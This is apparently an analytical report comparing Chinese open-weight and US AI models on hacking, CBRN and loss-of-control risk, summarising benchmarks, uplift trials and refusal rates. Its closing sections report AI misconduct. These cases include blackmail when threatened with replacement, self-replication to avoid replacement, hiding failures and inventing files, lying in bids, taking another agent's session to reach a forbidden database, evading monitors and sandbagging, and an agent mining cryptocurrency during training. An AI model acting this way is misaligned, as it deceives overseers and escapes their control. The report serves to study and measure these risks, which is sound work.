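Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It can transfer some of the stronger model's abilities at much lower cost than developing them independently. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

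The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 did so well on general benchmarks but so much worse at building exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little exploit development. A model trained on those answers would learn to program but not to build exploits. On ExploitBench, the leading American models averaged 76.2% with their filters off, more than twice Kimi K3's score.

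The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The Decoder's report of the accusation includes no logs, account records or other direct evidence. The test scores are consistent with distillation, but they would look the same if Moonshot AI had put less effort into training the model to hack. Clark says the company may instead have tuned Kimi K3 to popular benchmarks in a way that made it less capable at other tasks.

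Distillation also doesn't explain the results of Z.ai's models well. If training on filtered answers made Chinese models worse at hacking, their cyber lag should be longer than their overall lag, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2's was shorter. GLM-5.3 then roughly caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits, even though restricted access to Mythos Preview would have made its outputs hard to collect. Z.ai attributes the improvement to practice on cyber tasks, which doesn't require a stronger model to supply the answers.

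Distillation may still have contributed to the models' general abilities, including the programming skill that hacking depends on. Better evidence would be Anthropic records linking large numbers of requests to Moonshot AI, or a detailed account of Kimi K3's training data. Without such evidence, it would be unwise to assume that stricter control of Claude's outputs would keep Chinese models months behind at hacking.

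### Why the next lag could be different

A lag in months can be misleading because it depends on how fast closed models were improving, as well as on how good the open-weight model is. On CAISI's scale, closed models took six months to get from about 800 points (GPT-5) to 999 (Opus 4.6). GPT-5.5 came out 11 weeks later and scored 261 points higher. An open-weight model that matched GPT-5 on the day Opus 4.6 came out would have been six months and about 200 points behind. One that matched Opus 4.6 on the day GPT-5.5 came out would have been only 11 weeks behind, but by 261 points.

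Faster progress among closed models could therefore partly explain why UK AISI's estimate of the gap fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. UK AISI says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Evaluators also tend to measure the lag on the day a new open-weight model comes out, when it is shortest. When GLM-5.2 was released in June, it was 4.3 months behind Opus 4.6. A month later, just before Kimi K3 appeared, GLM-5.2 was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to more than five months. A single release can then close much of the gap, as GLM-5.3 did for exploit development two months after GLM-5.2.

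The newest results conflict, and they don't show whether the gap grew or shrank over the autumn. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap for GLM-5.3 is longer than most cyber estimates for GLM-5.2. But in UK AISI's December tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which was only about four months older. The two results aren't directly comparable because UK AISI's tests cover three simulated networks, while Barry's index covers cyber ability more broadly.

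No open-weight model has yet completed Zero Energy, the hardened network that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into, and the lag for that ability will remain unknown until one does. It could be short if another developer repeats Z.ai's success with training on cyber tasks, or long or even permanent if developers withhold the weights of models that can do it, as DeepSeek's new risk policy allows.

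## What do the tests show about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons?

A model can carry out a cyber attack entirely on computers, but someone has to make a chemical or biological weapon in a laboratory, so tests of a model on its own cover only part of the work. The best Chinese open-weight models now score far above human experts on written tests of virology and of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. There is much less public evidence on whether these models help a person do the laboratory work. Evaluators have done little testing of any kind on the models' chemical weapons capabilities, and none of the main evaluations measured what the models can do with radiological or nuclear weapons.

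### From a test score to a weapon

A person who wanted to make a biological weapon with a model's help would need general scientific knowledge, the ability to work out why an experiment failed, a plan with all the steps in the right order, practical laboratory skill, and the materials and equipment. A model can supply much of the knowledge, problem-solving and planning in writing. It can also describe techniques and advise on equipment, but the person still has to learn the techniques and obtain the equipment.

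Each kind of test covers a different part of this chain:

| Kind of test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Scientific knowledge | Whether the model can apply the knowledge to an experiment |
| Troubleshooting tests | Finding out why a written procedure would fail | Problems that appear only at the bench |
| Agent tasks | Completing a design step on a computer | Whether the design works physically |
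| Planning trials | Whether people write better plans with a model | Whether they could carry out the plan |
| Laboratory trials | Whether people do better practical work with a model | Access to restricted materials |

Only the two kinds of trial involve people, so only they can measure uplift directly. To do so, they need a comparison group that has the internet and other ordinary sources but no model. Without that group, a trial can show that one model is more helpful than another, but not that either is more helpful than a search engine.

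### Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 results

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models in July 2025, including DeepSeek's R1-0528 and several of Alibaba's Qwen models. It divided the path to a biological attack into six stages: having the idea, designing the agent, acquiring materials, building it, releasing it and amplifying the effects. Its question sets mainly covered the idea and design stages, and its troubleshooting tests mainly covered the building stage. The laboratory did not test other abilities, such as autonomous biological research, because no standard tests existed.

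WMDP-Biology has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on knowledge close to what making a biological weapon would require. The published set omits the most sensitive material. R1-0528 scored 86.3%, just below the top score of 87.7% from OpenAI's o4-mini. Human experts scored 60.5%, but only two were tested, and they worked without reference materials.

All the models beat the experts on this test, even Qwen-2.5-7b, which scored 73.5%. That model has only seven billion parameters, so it can run on an ordinary personal computer, and it is clearly not as capable as an expert virologist. Because such a small model passes so easily, the test is little help in identifying which of the larger models are dangerous.

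The troubleshooting tests separated the models better. On ProtocolQA, a model reads a laboratory procedure, learns that something went wrong and picks a remedy from a list. BioLP-Bench is harder because the model gets no list. It has to find an error planted in the procedure and ignore harmless mistakes.

| | ProtocolQA | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 79.0% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 20.9% |
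| Qwen-3-32b | 63.0% | 18.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.2% | 30.3% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 64.8% | 45.1% |

R1-0528 beat every other model on ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test, and almost matched the experts. On BioLP-Bench, which requires models to find errors without a list of options, it found barely half as many as the experts and fewer than half as many as o4-mini. Choosing from a list is evidently much easier than noticing a problem unprompted. Someone whose experiment has failed has no list of answers to choose from, so BioLP-Bench is the better guide to how useful a model would be. The Chinese models were well behind on that test in 2025.

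The laboratory could not rule out that most models were in its yellow zone, the middle of its three risk levels, for biological and chemical risks, but it did not establish that they were. Its method also considers the user and the setting, whereas the tests addressed only the models' abilities. The laboratory describes its automated tests as substitutes for studies of people. A stronger conclusion would have required a detailed account of how a particular kind of attacker could use the model, and evidence that the model would make a difference.

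These results are now old. DeepSeek has since replaced R1 with the V4 series, and Liu and colleagues did not repeat the biological and chemical tests in the laboratory's February 2026 update. The closest follow-up is Concordia AI's November 2026 study, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 ranked below the best open and closed models in both biology and chemistry.

### Newer scores on virology and pathogens

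The most detailed recent scores come from an American company that wanted to release an open-weight model of its own. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares its model, Beam, with 12 other open-weight models, eight of them Chinese. Four of the tests are question sets from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological security:

| Test | Number of questions | Experts' reference score | Best Chinese model |
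|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 200 | 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| Advanced research problems | 96 | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
| Virology | 107 | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Human pathogens | 100 | 31% | GLM-5.2, 60.7% |

The virology and pathogen tests cover practical laboratory work and troubleshooting, so they deal with later steps toward a biological weapon than WMDP-Biology does. The virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, while the pathogen test covers the kinds of virus that biosecurity experts worry about most.

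Guessing can't explain these scores. On three of the tests (all but the research problems), each question lists several statements, usually four to ten, and the model has to pick every true one and no false ones. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question about one time in 1,000. This strict marking also helps to explain why the experts scored so low, since a single mistake made the whole answer wrong.

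The Chinese models scored about the same as each other on these tests. On virology, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52%, and Kimi K3 and its predecessor Kimi K2.6 both scored 50.5%. On pathogens, Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored 60%, and Beam, an American model, came first with 61%. With only 100 questions, gaps of this size are too small to rank the models.

Marking is less certain for the advanced research problems because the models write free-form answers. Reflection AI had three models (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B) vote on whether each answer was correct, and all three were also among the models it was comparing. They worked from an expert's answer and marking guide but may still have shared some mistakes with the models they marked.

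Reflection AI tested no closed models on these questions, so its results don't show how far behind Claude or GPT the Chinese models are. The best public evidence on that comes from SaferAI, which, according to The Next Web, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both biology and hacking. Scores on general science are also close. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered 91.4% of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5.

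### Agent tasks

Two tasks from SecureBio's ABC-Bench go beyond answering questions. In one, an agent must divide a long DNA sequence into shorter pieces that a laboratory could order and join back together, and a program checks the design. Designing such pieces is routine in legitimate biology, but it normally takes some training, and an attacker might need to do it too.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced a valid design in every attempt that Reflection AI scored. Eleven of the 13 models solved all ten sequences at least once in three attempts. At least on a computer, this design step is therefore no longer an obstacle to anyone who can run one of these models, but nobody ordered the pieces or tried to join them.

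The other task tests whether an agent can get a DNA sequence past the checks that suppliers run to catch dangerous orders, and still recover the original sequence. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 46.2%. Again there were only ten sequences, three models marked the results, and the agents worked against screening tools in a closed test environment. A real supplier may use different tools, check the customer's identity, or have a person review the order, so the score isn't an estimate of how often a real order would get through. It is still a reason for suppliers to test their own screening against current models.

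Developers of closed models have gone further with this kind of test. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI listed tests of virology troubleshooting, open-ended questions about procedures, and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists usually pick up from one another and seldom write down. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes newer tests. In one, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics, so it can't have seen the answers in training. In another, an outside firm measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself, using three harmless organisms. No results from equally demanding tests are public for a Chinese open-weight model.

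### Would the models answer a dangerous question?

CAISI's biology test measured how willingly and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answered, not whether its answers were accurate. GLM-5.2 answered far more of the questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested. Published jailbreaks had a limited effect on it and often made its answers less detailed. CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary users face, but ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights. The gap therefore reflects both differences in refusal training and the American companies' filters. This makes the test a fair comparison of how easily the models can be misused, but a poor comparison of how well the companies trained them.

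Reflection AI found low refusal rates across a wider set of Chinese models. It used BioTIER, a SecureBio test with 398 high-risk requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. None of the eight Chinese models refused more than 35.9% of the high-risk requests. The non-Chinese models Beam and Muse Glimmer refused 64.6% and 77.1%, and Muse Glimmer's rate was the highest. All the Chinese models answered at least 97.7% of the harmless requests. Like CAISI, Reflection AI counted an answer as compliance even if it was wrong or incomplete.

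In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory found that refusal rates varied widely on SOSBench, a set of disguised requests for hazardous help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 95.6% of the biology questions, o4-mini 74.8%, DeepSeek's R1-0528 50.4% and DeepSeek-V3 only 12.8%. The two DeepSeek models differed by almost 38 percentage points, so a model's country of origin is a poor predictor of how it will respond.

The risk from a model depends on both its knowledge and its willingness to answer dangerous questions. A model that has little knowledge poses little danger even if it answers everything, while a knowledgeable model that refuses reliably helps only the people who can get around its refusals. GLM-5.2 has expert-level scores on the virology and pathogen questions, and it answers many of the sensitive questions it receives. Neither kind of test shows whether its answers to the dangerous questions are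 good enough to act on. CAISI could find out by having experts mark the answers for accuracy, though it would probably keep the results secret.

### Do people achieve more with a model?

Reflection AI also ran a trial with people, the only public one among these evaluations to use a Chinese open-weight model. It recruited 20 people with no scientific education and at most an undergraduate degree. Ten used Kimi K3 and ten used an early version of Beam. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic influenza virus, with only the model to help them. They had no laboratory, and nobody tried out the plans.

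An expert marked each plan against 14 requirements. The number of requirements met made up 80% of the score, and progress through the sequence of stages made up the rest. The average score was 6.6 for the Kimi K3 group and 0.4 for the Beam group. But eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

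Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons, but the trial is too small to support this. Only one of ten people produced a good plan, so the share of similar people who could do so is very uncertain. The trial also had no group working without a model, so it's unclear what that person would have managed with a search engine. The best result also matters more than the average here, because a single capable person could do the harm.

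The trial shows that most novices can't get a usable plan out of Kimi K3 in an afternoon, even though the model scores 60% on the pathogen test. To get one, a person has to know what to ask, recognise a bad answer and keep going, and the test scores don't measure these skills.

Larger trials with other models found different results for written and practical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions with either language models or the internet alone. The models raised accuracy from roughly 5% to over 17%, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by about four. Novices with models scored 27.7% on the virology test, compared with 5.1% for those without, and 41.3% on the pathogen test, compared with 10.4%.

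*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial of practical laboratory work. Novices came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either language models or only the internet. The novices attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5% of the group with models and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core of this work, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance.

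Models gave novices a great deal of help with written questions but little measurable help with laboratory work. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are older than all the Chinese models in Reflection AI's comparison. Researchers would need a new trial to find out whether Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 would help novices more in the laboratory. Reflection AI says it has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

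### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Most public evidence on chemical weapons comes from one question set, WMDP-Chemistry. It has 408 multiple-choice questions, on which two human experts scored 43.3%. In July 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 78.9%, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 79.4%. In November 2026, GLM-5.3 had the best score in Reflection AI's comparison at 78.2%, followed by GLM-5.2 at 77.5% and Kimi K3 at 77%.

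The scores have barely changed in 16 months, although the models have become much better at almost everything else. One reason may be that the scores are already near the highest achievable, because some questions are ambiguous or depend on obscure facts. Another possible reason is that Reflection AI did not let the models reason before answering, and only checked which of the four answer letters each model assigned the highest probability. In either case, WMDP-Chemistry is no longer much use for tracking changes in the risk.

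Refusal rates on chemistry questions varied widely in 2025. On one set of explicitly harmful questions, Shanghai AI Laboratory found that DeepSeek-V3 refused 3.3% and R1-0528 refused 18.5%. American models ranged from 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92.7% for Meta's small Llama-3.1-8b. On SOSBench's chemistry questions, DeepSeek-V3 refused 47.6% and R1-0528 refused 61.0%. Both refused a larger share of these than of SOSBench's biology questions. At least for Chinese models, there are no public chemistry equivalents of the virology troubleshooting tests or the trials with people.

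The public evidence on radiological and nuclear weapons covers only whether models refuse requests for help. FAR.AI included both types of weapon when it tried to get past DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards, and some broader rankings cover them only as part of a combined category. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which grades developers on the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, relies on SOSBench for the whole CBRN domain, so a developer's CBRN grade shows how often its models refuse to help, not whether they could have helped.

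Reflection AI has no radiological or nuclear category. Even the much-discussed GLM-5.3 has received little public testing outside hacking. CAISI's assessment and the one by Fasano and colleagues were both about hacking.

There are good security reasons for some of this silence. A realistic set of questions about weapons would show an attacker which problems matter most, and the marking scheme would show how to solve them. Reflection AI's advisers left several important requirements out of their marking scheme so that it would not be useful to anyone. Detailed results could also show an attacker which model to download for which task. CAISI describes its cyber safeguard test in some detail, including the number of requests and their topics, but gives its biology test only two short sentences. Much of the relevant information about nuclear weapons is secret by law, so an independent evaluator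 may be unable to write good questions or check the answers.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a government has found something worrying, found nothing, or not looked. The published tests avoid the most dangerous topics and measure knowledge related to what an attacker needs, so a model's score may overstate or understate its ability in those topics. Governments could reduce the problem without revealing test content by publishing which weapons they tested for, what kind of test they used, and whether the model passed a threshold they had set in advance.

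### Do high scores mean real danger?

People worried by the scores point out that laboratory experience used to be hard to get without joining a laboratory, because a beginner needed a supervisor who could look at a failed experiment and suggest what to change. The virology and pathogen tests were designed around this kind of advice, and Chinese models that anyone can download now score higher on them than specialists. The models can also work on a problem for hours, don't report suspicious questions, and refuse requests fairly rarely.

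Sceptics answer that skills such as keeping cells alive take practice, and that written advice is a poor substitute. The laboratory trial and the history of WMDP-Biology support this view. If a lack of written knowledge were the main obstacle, a seven-billion-parameter model that outscores experts on that benchmark would already have removed it, and later models would have little left to add.

Some of this disagreement is about whether to measure the risk in relative or absolute terms. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice has a 10% chance of producing a sound plan and a 1% chance of then carrying it out in a laboratory, so the overall chance of success is 0.1%. If a model raises the chance of a sound plan to 40% without helping with the practical work, the overall chance rises to 0.4%. The risk has quadrupled, as the worried side would expect, but the person will still almost certainly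 fail, as the sceptics say. Whether 0.4% is tolerable depends on how many people try and how much damage one success would do. If the weapon could start a pandemic, even a small chance per attempt is serious when many people try.

The example also shows that a better plan would help a trained biologist much more, in absolute terms, than a novice, because the biologist already has a good chance of carrying it out. According to an expert analysis that Shanghai AI Laboratory relies on, more powerful language models would help skilled individuals and organised groups considerably but novices only moderately, although troubleshooting help would benefit novices significantly too. The trials have recruited novices, whose poor results at the bench are reassuring about amateurs but don't show how much a model would help a biology graduate with access to a university laboratory.

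For now, the evidence supports the sceptics on novices, though the best trial used models from mid-2025. The question is still open for people with some training, and the high troubleshooting scores are a good reason to take it seriously. In a useful next trial, one group of such people would use a current open-weight model with its refusals removed, a similar group would have only the internet, and both would do harmless practical work that requires the same skills.

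Developers are making release decisions without such a trial. Reflection AI judged Beam's biological and chemical risk to be limited, largely because Beam adds little to what Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and other downloadable models already offer. That argument is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer compares its model with the strongest one already available, small steps could add up to a model that gives substantial help, without anyone having decided that this was acceptable. DeepSeek's new policy adds fixed red lines to the comparison to prevent this. For biology, someone would still have to measure how close a model is to the line, which can't be done with question sets on which the models already beat the experts.

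## Do the models deceive, copy themselves or resist control?

Loss of control requires a model that can work for long periods without help, keep running where its operators can't reach it, and avoid detection. The model must also tend to do these things when nobody wants it to.

In tests, Chinese open-weight models often make false claims and hide failures, and GLM-5.2 used blackmail in about half the runs of one staged scenario. There is much less evidence that any of them could escape human control and stay free. Baptista and Chen of Reuters looked for a case in which one had done so independently and found none.

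### Could a model keep going without people?

SaferAI used SWE-Bench Pro as a stand-in for autonomy. In this benchmark, an agent gets a real software project and a description of a change, and must edit the code until it passes a set of tests. GLM-5.2 completed 44% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 59%. The work takes many steps without human help, as an escape would, but each task has a clear goal and nobody is trying to stop the agent. The scores are better evidence that a model can keep working through a long task than that it can evade control.

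Scores also depend on who runs the test. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports Z.ai's own score of 62.1% for GLM-5.2, which is 18 points above SaferAI's score for the same model and higher than SaferAI's score for GPT-5.5. Differences in agent software and token budgets could explain much of this gap. SaferAI's comparison of the two models is more useful than either single score for GLM-5.2, and CAISI's results support SaferAI's ranking. On a software-engineering test that had not leaked into training data, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed well below Claude Opus 4.6.

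Another way to measure autonomy is the length of the tasks a model can finish. METR, an American research non-profit, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an agent completes in half of its attempts. Liu and colleagues cite METR's finding that this length has doubled about every seven months. If Chinese models are four to seven months behind on such tasks, as they are on hacking, they should manage tasks half to two thirds as long as those the best closed models can finish. This is a rough inference, and the gap would be larger if progress has sped up since METR's estimate.

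Self-copying is a more direct test of whether a model could survive an attempt to switch it off. Liu and colleagues define self-replication as setting up a complete, working copy on another machine without human supervision. The agent has to find its own weights and software, get access to a second computer, move the files and start the copy. In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University said that a system running Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had done this unprompted after learning that it would be replaced (Stan, 2026, *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals*).

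Qwen2.5-72B is far weaker than today's leading models, so the steps are evidently not very difficult for a model with access to a suitable computer. Size is a bigger obstacle for the newest models. Kimi K3 is nearly 40 times as large as Qwen2.5-72B. Moving it over a one-gigabit connection would take about three hours, and somebody would have to pay for the servers to run the copy.

Open weights make one of the steps easier, because an agent can download its own weights instead of stealing them. But one more copy of a model that anyone can download is not in itself a loss of control. The danger would come from a copy that kept acting and paying for its computers with nobody in charge, and the Fudan test did not cover that.

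Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested self-replication on a wider set of models. In July 2025 it placed most of them in its green zone for this risk and some reasoning models in the yellow zone. Its February 2026 update added a scenario with scarce computing resources and repeated threats to terminate the agent. The Chinese models in that update included GLM-4.7 and a version of Kimi K2, both well behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

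The laboratory also tested for uncontrolled AI research, in which a system might improve itself or its successors faster than people could check the changes. No model reached the yellow line for this risk in July 2025. The 2026 tests covered a narrower problem that Liu and colleagues call "misevolution", which can occur when an agent adds to its own memory and tools. For example, an agent may remember a shortcut that once earned a good score and use it again where it is unsafe, or save a malicious tool and reuse it.

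Both problems persisted at rates that Liu and colleagues call non-negligible, and safety reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection. Agents that interacted with one another on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not appear to become less safe. These tests measure how safely an agent changes itself, and provide little evidence on whether a Chinese model could carry out important AI research.

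### Blackmail

SaferAI adapted Anthropic's agentic misalignment experiments. In the blackmail scenario, a model that manages a company's email reads that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Nobody tells the model to use this information.

SaferAI tested models for three harmful acts, including blackmail, under four goal conditions and three threat conditions, with 30 runs for each of the 36 combinations. Varying the goal and the threat separately helps show which produces the behaviour. GLM-5.2 chose blackmail in 57% of runs when it had a goal and faced replacement, and in 43% when the company restricted its permissions instead. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 took no harmful action.

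These percentages represent 17 and 13 runs out of 30 per condition. The difference in rates between the two threats could easily be due to chance, and the true rate under threat of replacement could be from about 40% to 73%. The difference between GLM-5.2 and the two American models is much too large to be due to chance.

The difference between Chinese and American models is also fairly new. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, DeepSeek R1 used blackmail in 79% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so in 96%. American models did not start out better behaved, so the later difference probably reflects what their developers did over the following year. However, Anthropic's scenario has been public since June 2025, and a developer could have trained a model to behave well in it without making the model more trustworthy elsewhere. A model may also behave well because it recognises the test.

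### False claims in everyday work

Blackmail is an extreme act in an unusual situation. Two other experiments gave agents more ordinary work, and both found dishonesty in nearly every model.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for simulated contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent knew what the client wanted and had a private profile of its own abilities, costs and limits. Its only goal was to win. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the agents claimed. A separate GPT-4o auditor compared the claims with the profiles and counted a session as deceptive if it contained at least one falsehood. The researchers found that the auditor's judgements closely matched those of people.

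These are the results when each agent submitted a single bid:

| Model | Deceptive sessions, deception not mentioned | Deceptive sessions, deception allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 88% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 84% | 92% |
| Kimi K2 | 88% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 94% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 90% |

Permission to deceive made little difference, because most bids already contained false claims without it. The Chinese models did slightly better than the American ones, but the gap between the best and worst models was only about five sessions across 50 scenarios. The false claims did little to win contracts. When nobody had mentioned deception, no model won more than 10% of its single bids.

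Ying and colleagues then let each agent review a session and rewrite its own instructions before trying again. When the rules allowed deception, Qwen's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it made false claims more often. Deceptive strategies still worked on new kinds of contract, while honest strategies often failed outside the setting where the agent developed them.

Baptista and Chen report that deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points in the Chinese models after this step. The 20-point rise may be in the share of turns that contained a false claim, because the share of deceptive sessions was already at least 84% and could not have risen that much.

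The experiment rewarded only persuasion, like a sales contest with no penalty for lying, which limits what it shows about a model's behaviour in other work. But such a use is plausible, since Chinese government guidance from May 2026 lists bidding and tendering among the areas where organisations could deploy agents.

The other experiment involved no contest and gave the models no reason to lie. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), Guo, Liu and colleagues gave 11 models 200 tasks that they could not complete as instructed, because a tool was broken or a file was missing or irrelevant. An honest agent would report the problem. The researchers counted an agent as deceptive if its final report implied success when its work had failed. They did not count made-up data as deception if the agent gave any hint that the data were invented.

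The table covers three of the five kinds of task, with 40 tasks of each kind:

| Model | Answered without saying it could not open the file | Silently used a different file | Invented a file that did not exist and presented it as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 98% | 63% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1-Terminus | 73% | 55% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70% | 58% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 68% | 55% |
| GLM-4.5 | 68% | 90% | 55% |
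| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 65% | 73% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% | 65% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 35% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 35% | 3% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 40% | 25% |

Chinese and American models behaved in similar ways in this study, as news coverage emphasised, but the Chinese models did so more often on average. The six Chinese models averaged 74% on the first measure, compared with 49% for the five American ones. The averages were 68% and 37% on the second measure, and 55% and 32% on the third. The American model Claude Sonnet 4 did about as badly as the Chinese models, so the developer's country is a poor guide to how any one model will behave. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

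GPT-5 scored zero on the third measure because it labelled its invented files as synthetic. Guo and colleagues note that OpenAI had trained the model specifically to deceive less, which suggests that developers can reduce deception.

Users can also reduce the rate of hidden failure, up to a point. Adding an instruction not to guess and to report any problem lowered it from 64% to 25% for DeepSeek V3.1-Terminus, from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5 and from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2. Removing the requirement to answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, also helped, for example lowering DeepSeek's rate from 88% to 48%. A fixed format may leave the agent no obvious place to report that something went wrong.

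Whether "deception" is the right word is debatable. In some logs, the agent recorded that it had found no value for a drug dose and then gave a specific number anyway. It had the information to answer honestly, but that does not show that it meant to mislead anyone. Guo and colleagues suggest instead that training causes this behaviour by rewarding answers that look complete and seldom penalising a model for ignoring an error message.

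A manager who reads only the final report can't correct a failure that the report conceals. Such failures therefore make an agent harder to supervise, even though none of these agents was trying to escape supervision.

### Combining ability and tendency

A model that often deceives but can do little is less worrying than one that can also act on a harmful aim without detection. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to measure the combination. They tested 13 models, ten of them Chinese, and gave each a score between 0 and 1 on three factors:

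- Misaligned motive: whether the model pursues aims that people did not intend, such as protecting itself or gaining power.
- Harmful capability: autonomy, hacking, and knowledge relevant to CBRN weapons.
- Monitoring evasion: whether the model can continue despite checks, for example by deceiving a monitor or deliberately underperforming.

The overall score is the product of the three factor scores, so a model needs a high score on all three to get a high overall score. Overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. They look small partly because of the multiplication. Three factor scores of 0.5 would give only 0.125, so a model with 0.17 must average more than 0.5 across the factors. Huang and colleagues describe the scores as below the level that might enable loss of control, but no experiment has established where that level is.

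The researchers built 20 scenarios, each with 20 variations, to test whether the score predicts how models behave. A model failed if it completed the harmful objective and a monitor, GPT-4.1, did not detect this in the record of the model's actions. The correlation between a model's overall score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

With only 13 models, the true correlation could be as low as about 0.5. The researchers also built the scenarios from the same motives and abilities that make up the score, so some agreement was likely. The score seems useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but no one has shown that it predicts real incidents.

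Three of Alibaba's Qwen models can run with or without a written reasoning stage. Turning it on raised their scores for misaligned motive by 18% to 33% and generally improved their capabilities. Reasoning may therefore increase both parts of the risk, motive and capability.

The models were good at recognising their situation, including signs of monitoring, with an average score of 0.71. They were much less likely to act against oversight, averaging 0.18 for deliberate underperformance and 0.21 for sabotage.

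Capability did not determine the ranking. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely and Gemini 3 Pro failed much more often, with the main difference in monitoring evasion. A Chinese model that catches up in capability could therefore resemble either one, depending on how its developer trains it.

The study also tested collusion between agents. In one case, an agent running on MiniMax-M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, needed a database that it had no permission to open. It got a second agent's session identifier under a false pretext and used it to copy the database. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B failed in 22% of the scenarios that involved such cooperation and in 48% of those where agents competed with one another.

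### Has anything happened outside a test?

The best-known incident involves ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the system that trained it. The system runs sandboxes, which are closed environments where the agent can act without affecting anything else, and trains the agent by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that earn a reward. According to Stan, ROME reached an outside machine and mined cryptocurrency until security systems stopped it.

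The ROME incident, in which the agent mined cryptocurrency during training, is more informative than another test with an invented company because no evaluator had staged a conflict. An agent makes a huge number of attempts during reinforcement learning, and some may lead to actions that its developers never considered. But the mining does not show that ROME had a lasting aim of its own, and its developers' security worked in the end.

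Stan also reports disclosures by two other companies. DeepSeek said in September 2026 that agents in its training system had tried to fake user requests. Z.ai disabled features of its coding tool after the tool had sent users' code to overseas servers without their consent. The DeepSeek case is evidence about how agents behave during training, but the Z.ai case looks more like a product privacy failure and should not count as a model resisting control.

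Baptista and Chen examined more than 200 documents and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with China's AI industry. They identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents using Chinese models deceived, copied themselves or tested boundaries. They found no evidence that such an agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. ROME's contact with an outside machine does not contradict this, because an agent can reach another machine without continuing to run beyond the developer's control.

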